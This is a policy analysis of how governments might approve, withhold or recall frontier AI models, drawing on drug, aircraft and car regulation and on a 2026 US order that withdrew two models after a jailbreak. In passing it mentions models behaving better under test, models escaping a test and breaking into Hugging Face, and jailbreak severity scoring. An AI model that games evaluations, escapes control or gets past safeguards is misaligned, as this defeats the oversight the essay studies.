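The last phase matters because earlier trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it strikes one in 10,000, the chance is only 26%, yet about 100 of every million users would suffer it. Companies are much slower to finish these later studies, because the drug is already on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

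Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate before approval, since they earn nothing from a drug they cannot sell. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with the technology industry, where rich companies budget for fines.

### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the new rules in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active chemical nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

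To estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years before it, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. Fifteen years of data is not much, and thalidomide might have made companies more cautious even without the law. But British companies knew about thalidomide too, and the United States went from introducing 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71.

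The 1962 law may have kept out some bad drugs, but it seems to have kept out many more good ones. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before the law, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors discovered their mistake, but sales barely fell. He also classified drugs using the American Medical Association's evaluations, and counted eight of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with two of 94 from 1964–70.

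Peltzman put the lost benefits at $300 million to $400 million a year, plus $50 million from weaker price competition. But patients saved perhaps $100 million by not buying drugs that did not work. He compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on all the medicines Americans bought.

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, though Peltzman's equation already accounted for that. Its better argument was that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the missing ones were mostly minor. Peltzman answered that the FDA's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. An FDA witness also objected that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. This was a fair criticism of any attempt to reduce safety to money, but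 patients also die waiting for good drugs.

In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's claim that Americans were not missing any valuable medicine. FDA staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block heart drugs, and that the agency had approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

Officials have a reason to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings into its approvals were too frequent to count. An AI regulator would face the same pressure. Everyone would know if it approved a model that criminals then used to shut down a hospital, but probably nobody would know if it delayed a model that would have found the flaw in the hospital's software first.

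Approval can be faster. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The manufacturers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, but overlapped steps they would normally have taken one after another.

### Aircraft: employees who check for the regulator

The FAA must certify the design of an airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has too few engineers to examine every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check the design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed its "authorized representatives" while they acted for the FAA.

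In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb.

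Democratic staff of the House committee that oversees aviation spent 18 months investigating. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), they describe what Boeing knew and the FAA did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The law did not require Boeing to share it.
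- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

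That crash happened on 29 October 2018. The day before, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS on the same Lion Air jet, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 on board.

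Between the crashes, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying, even though it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

The committee blamed Boeing's pressure to compete with Airbus, its bad assumptions about pilots and its secrecy. It also accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's request. Boeing and the FAA both said the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as proof that the rules needed fixing.

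Congress changed the rules for certifying aircraft in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each authorized representative, and a manager who interferes with one can be fined. Before it delegates work on a critical new feature, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law could not guarantee that factories would build each aircraft correctly. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold it in place.

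Flying became much safer during decades of delegation, so the MAX is weak evidence that delegation never works. But the FAA had full power to refuse the certificate and did not use it, because it depended on Boeing to tell it what to examine. An AI regulator with the power to block releases would depend on developers in the same way. METR's staff at Anthropic have one advantage over Boeing's representatives, because Anthropic does not employ them, but they have no legal duty to tell a regulator what they find.

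### Cars: sell first, repair later

In 1965 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused carmakers of neglecting safety in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and Congress created the present American system of car safety regulation the following year. The standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly prescribe results. In one test, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the forces on the dummy's head and chest must stay below set limits. The manufacturer decides how to meet the standard, does whatever testing it thinks necessary and certifies the car itself. NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them.

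If a manufacturer discovers a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA and must then repair the cars for free. NHTSA can also investigate complaints and order a recall.

This system lets new cars reach customers quickly, but defects may take years to discover. Some General Motors engineers knew for about a decade that an ignition switch could slip out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. NHTSA staff considered an investigation in 2007 and decided against it. General Motors began recalling the cars only in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Approval before sale might have missed the fault too, because the switch usually worked.

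Traffic deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by about 80% between 1966 and 2019. Better roads, seat-belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving account for some of the decline, so it does not show that self-certification is the best system. European countries instead require approval before a new type of car goes on sale.

Recalls could work better for some AI models than they do for cars. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, much as Tesla fixed about two million cars with a software update after a recall in December 2023. That would not work for a downloadable model, and any recall comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

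### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A company applies to sell a medicine for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and a trial can measure whether blood pressure falls. A general-purpose model has no single result to measure, which is why Wang and colleagues think it is so hard to test.

Medicines are also easier to define than AI models. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell note that firms keep modifying AI models, so officials would have to decide when one has become a new product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that safety tests should be based on how a model is deployed instead of a general description of it. A regulator that applied this literally would have to approve each hospital's and each bank's version separately.

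Drug regulators know many of the ways a medicine can do harm. For example, they look for liver damage because the liver breaks down many drugs, and they have decades of data on how often drugs damage it. Also, unlike a failed drug, which can sit harmlessly on a shelf, a model can do damage before anyone applies to sell it, as Hugging Face found.

Aircraft engineers estimate the risk of failure even more precisely. They generally accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if they expect it less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one such failure in about 67 years. Engineers calculate this risk from the known failure rates of parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This is why many experts criticised Boeing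 for letting MCAS rely on a single sensor.

Safety calculations did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes because Boeing assumed that pilots would cope if MCAS malfunctioned. Boeing misjudged how people would respond, and people's behavior is a much larger part of the risk with a general-purpose AI model, which some users deliberately try to make fail. The model's failures are also not independent, since one person can publish a jailbreak and thousands can copy it.

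*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) cites a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that tests could not yet show with confidence that a system was safe. The problem remained in October 2026, when METR expressed similar doubts about Anthropic's methods.

### Testing for one danger at a time

Supporters of AI testing can reply that a regulator could test a model for specific dangers without certifying it as safe for every use. NHTSA's crash test measures injuries in one kind of collision, not seat comfort. An AI regulator could likewise test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, and let schools decide how students may use it for homework.

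Some of these tests already resemble drug trials. In one, Anthropic scored two groups on planning a biological weapon, and the only difference between them was that one group had Claude Opus 4. The test didn't require anyone to understand how the model worked inside. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where researchers can establish that a drug works before they know why. But it warns that AI systems change over time and depend heavily on their setting, which makes the results harder to interpret.

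This reply answers much of the objection about general use, but showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that a drug works. Unlike patients taking a drug, attackers deliberately search for the one request that gets a harmful result. If testers try 300 independent jailbreaks and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. At a rate just under 1%, a million attempts would still succeed almost 10,000 times.

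A model might also behave better in a test than in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company deliberately installed software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could teach a model to behave better when tested even if its developer did not intend this, so regulators would also need evidence from real use.

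Targeted tests also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tested how mortgage companies would cope with bad economic conditions, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulation also began before its science was mature. The pharmaceutical company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968, according to Seidman. Testing methods improved partly because companies needed evidence to get approval. The AI Now Institute thinks a similar requirement could make AI systems less opaque and more reliable. *Certified Safe* (2024) also treats approval of frontier models as a serious option, but recommends several preparatory steps before a regulator gets the power to require it.

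An agency with poor tests would give the public false confidence in the models it approved, so it could start by requiring developers to run specified tests and report the results, and refuse approval only for dangers it had learned to measure. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI but credits the FDA with having to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

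## Government power to hold back or withdraw an AI model

No US agency approves AI models before release the way the FDA approves medicines. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. Congress had passed no law on when officials may do this. China has had such rules since 2023.

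### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask whether an unfinished model counted as a "covered frontier model", then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test.

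The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not its public release, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer that lets security firms use a model for a month before its public launch might therefore have to show it to officials two months before the launch. Companies had argued that a longer review would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

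Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One says nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, so officials cannot use that section to make a developer take part. The other says the order gives nobody a right a court could enforce, so a developer that volunteered could not sue under it if officials kept its model for 45 days.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with looser guardrails, to a small group of vetted partners. The government then learned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable.

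At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials and Amazon and trained its new classifier. CAISI tested the classifier along with the old safeguards. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

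### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

The main disagreement is over what the jailbreak allowed people to do. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, writes that Amazon's report is said to have described a way to access Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China using it. If that is right, the order is easy to defend. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of its skill at hacking, and a serious enough flaw in Fable's guardrails would have given that skill to anyone with an account.

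Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the software flaws in the demonstration as minor and already known. It later tested much weaker models and found that they could do the same work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps.

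However, officials had to act before most of those tests. On 12 June they knew that someone had got past a three-day-old safeguard, and they could not be sure how much further an attacker might get. Most of the public evidence in Anthropic's favour comes from Anthropic itself, including the statement that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is awkward for the government if it is accurate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises Trump's AI policy, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

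Uncertainty is a good reason for a short pause but a weaker one for 18 days of restrictions without a published explanation. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and on the day of the order Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

Nationality was also a strange basis for the restriction. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can, and a foreign spy can use an American's account. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have cut off Canadian hospital security staff but left Fable available to American criminals. Meanwhile, the weaker models that could reproduce the demonstration stayed on sale.

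Based on public information, Anthropic has the better argument about how dangerous the jailbreak was. The government may have had evidence that would change this assessment, but it has not published any.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The jailbreak scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google has four scores:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow.
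2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skilled work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would get a low score for capability gain, because weaker models could do as much. With a scale like this, officials could have asked Anthropic for its scores on the Friday and had CAISI check them over the following days.

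The companies still have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5. One jailbreak helps experts carry out a single devastating attack but is very hard to use and to find, so it scores 5, 1, 1 and 1. Another is mildly useful in every respect and scores 2, 2, 2 and 2. Adding the scores gives both jailbreaks 8, while multiplying them gives the first 5 and the second 16. A government that cares most about catastrophes would want a rule that treats any jailbreak with a very high capability gain as serious, whatever its other scores.

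The scale measures capability gain against existing tools, which keep improving. As stronger open models appear, the same jailbreak will score lower each year, even though attackers can do more harm than before. Discoverability can rise within an hour if someone posts the method online.

The scale was also designed mainly to guide developers. Anthropic promised to start deploying fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. A government would still need a law specifying which scores allow it to demand a fix and which allow it to withdraw a model.

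### An export law used as a recall power

The Commerce Department never published the order, so lawyers have had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Chipmakers regularly receive these "is-informed" letters about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it, because it covered every foreign national in the world and concerned models that no export control had previously restricted.

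Export law commonly covers foreigners inside the United States. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California as an export to the engineer's home country. Other parts of the order fit the law less well. The reported worry was about hacking, not weapons of mass destruction, and Fable's customers received only the model's answers, not the model itself. In 2009 the department advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export. A court might have accepted one of these objections, although judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

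Anthropic would have found it hard to get that far. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary, but Congress exempted decisions under the export control act from that kind of review. So Anthropic would have had to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Just Security also notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Department of War. No public evidence shows this. But if the order is secret, a company in such a dispute whose model has also been jailbroken cannot tell from the order whether the government was reacting to the jailbreak or the dispute.

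### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing without a statute

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but officials asked it to start with a limited one. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

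In early August the administration reportedly finished the review framework that Trump's order had called for. It did not publish the framework. The Center for American Progress argues that together these steps amount to a licensing system that the president created in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. It also says the export controls starkly contradict the June order.

Strictly speaking, they did not contradict the order, which says only that its own section on frontier models gives nobody the power to require licences. It does not affect any powers the Commerce Department has under other laws. But a company that read the order as a promise to keep releases voluntary would have felt misled ten days later.

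Whether GPT-5.6 needed a licence depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Under a licensing law, a general launch without permission would have been illegal, but no known law forbade it in June 2026. However, OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its main new product overnight, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business, and that threat put pressure on it much as a law would have.

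An informal request can be worse for a company than a licensing law. A licence applicant can read the test and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI received a request, and a court can hardly overturn a request the company has agreed to. The delay lasted only 12 days, and the administration may have used the time for sensible tests, but outsiders cannot check whether it did, and the next delay could be much longer.

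Keeping the tests secret makes some sense. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn what officials worry about most. But these reasons don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a developer can object. The think tank gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but if it did under an unpublished framework, it might go undiscovered.

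### What Congress is considering

Representative Lori Trahan called the government's approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). She and Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any substantial later training (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (press release, Capitol Releases). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill still let developers decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat.

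By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

When Anthropic lost Fable, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own draft bill, which it showed to legislators and which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or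 a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have had 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

The Fable order would almost certainly have failed this test, since nobody has shown that the jailbreak was about to cause damage on that scale. Because the test requires an "imminent" risk, it might also fail to cover many dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. On average that is 1,000 deaths, twenty times the bill's threshold. Yet a court might well decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance at some unknown date is not an imminent risk.

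Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This is plausible because, once Congress had listed narrow grounds for blocking a model, a court might doubt that officials could still use a broader law to do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Anthropic's fear of vague powers is understandable after June, but a company that sells models also gains from a test that officials can rarely meet.

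### Three bills in December 2026

By the first week of December, there were three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them for Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much the government would do itself:

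| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block | The Secretary of Commerce | The government, by withholding approval | The government, by intervening |
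| Main ground | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet federal safety standards | The developer has no approval for the model | The model is dangerous, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing system of the three. If its regulator were short of staff, models would have to wait, whereas the same shortage under the FRONTIER Act would let a dangerous model through, because officials would have to notice the danger and act. The revised act also needs a definition of danger if it has no binding standards. The July text, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), defined a catastrophic risk using the same figures as Anthropic's draft, 50 people or $1 billion, but required the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A 1 in 1,000 chance of a terrible epidemic could be material without being imminent.

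The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in companies' internal work. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so they might already have been present when OpenAI's models escaped from their test. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could not do all this on its present budget, so carrying out the law would depend on later funding decisions.

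Verification organisations would need less public money, but someone has to choose and pay them. If developers do both, the proposed legislation could repeat TRUSTe's problem, since TRUSTe's income came from the websites it certified. The government could avoid this by assigning a verifier to each model and charging the developer a fixed fee.

An earlier outline of the SAFE AI Act promised due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Appeals under all three bills depend mainly on whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies. It does by default, so a developer could ask a court to overturn a refusal or a blocking order unless the final law provides otherwise. If legislators copied the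 export control act's exemption, a developer would have little more protection than Anthropic had in June.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other parts of the Act would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop models without the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision. For comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.2 in the 18 months to November 2026. Testing under the other two bills would have to wait for the verification organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the private market in the July version of the FRONTIER Act to take years to set up.

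None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills expire, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto a bill, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor in early December.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China's interim rules on generative AI have required companies to get official acceptance for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The procedure is called a "filing", but a company cannot open the service to the public until the authorities accept the filing. The company assesses its own model and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The local office reviews the application, may test the model itself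 and passes the application to the national office.

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Many of these were not frontier models, but the numbers show that a large bureaucracy can process hundreds of applications.

A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks and tells companies how to test for them. Three of its requirements are:

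- The company takes at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- It takes at least 300 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It takes at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

The last requirement limits how often a model may wrongly refuse requests, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse anything slightly sensitive. The American laws on frontier AI set no such limit. Companies can also read the standard and test their models before applying, whereas an American developer has to ask officials whether its model is above a classified threshold.

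However, the Chinese standard was written mainly for a different purpose. The first group of risks it lists is violations of "core socialist values", such as content that undermines the state. The rest include discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of other people's rights. A censor may accept a model that answers one in 20 forbidden questions, but that rate would be far too high for questions about making a biological weapon. The rules also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a break-in during an internal test.

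Chinese developers have released many strong models under these rules, so prior approval need not stop an AI industry, but it can slow one down. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and could not open it to the public until the end of August. The system also shows how a government can use its power over releases to control models' answers. The Center for American Progress worries that the US administration, which has already issued an order against "woke AI", could secretly demand changes to a model's answers in return for allowing its release.

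### What a fair power to stop a release needs

A government that can stop a model should say in advance what would lead it to do so. It can keep its test questions secret and still publish the kinds of danger it tests for, how severe the danger must be and who decides. The criteria should exclude a model's political opinions. They should also specify how likely the harm must be, because the choice between "imminent" and "material" can matter more than whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 500.

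The developer needs to see the evidence. If officials had given Anthropic a written account of the jailbreak on 12 June, the company could have started comparing it with other models that evening, and both sides would have known whether they were discussing the same jailbreak. Some evidence will be too sensitive to share, but a judge can examine it in private, as American judges already do in some national security cases.

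A deadline matters because a withdrawal is most valuable at the beginning, when nobody knows how bad the problem is. Suppose a withdrawal costs customers $10 million a day, and officials think there is a 2% chance each day that a jailbreak will lead to a $1 billion attack. The withdrawal prevents an average of $20 million of harm a day, which is more than it costs. After three days, tests show that the chance is really 0.1%. The withdrawal now prevents only $1 million of harm a day, for a net loss of $9 million. If it lasted 18 days, as the Fable order did, the last 15 would lose $135 million.

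The rule American courts use for temporary restraining orders would suit emergency orders against AI models. When a judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. Officials could likewise have to show new test results to renew an order against a model, which would give them a reason to finish the tests quickly.

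Court review has to be quick as well. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's supply chain case almost seven months after the Department of War's designation. After a delay that long, a withdrawn model would be out of date, and the company would have lost most of what it was suing over. A law could require a hearing within days and give the judge an independent technical adviser, since few judges can assess a jailbreak alone. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction. That might help end a restriction that had lasted for months, but Congress rarely acts within weeks, and the override would give rich developers another group to lobby.

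The EU already has some of these protections. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission may first offer the developer a structured dialogue and can accept binding commitments instead. But the Act requires only that such a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so developers will not know how much danger justifies a recall until the Commission orders one.

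Equal treatment means officials should compare a model with its rivals before they withdraw it. If five other models offer the same dangerous help, removing one punishes its developer without protecting anybody. Officials could act against all of them if the danger were great enough, but an American order could not remove a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 worldwide. The power to stop a release is therefore most useful when a model is clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download, and officials have to use it before other models become as dangerous.
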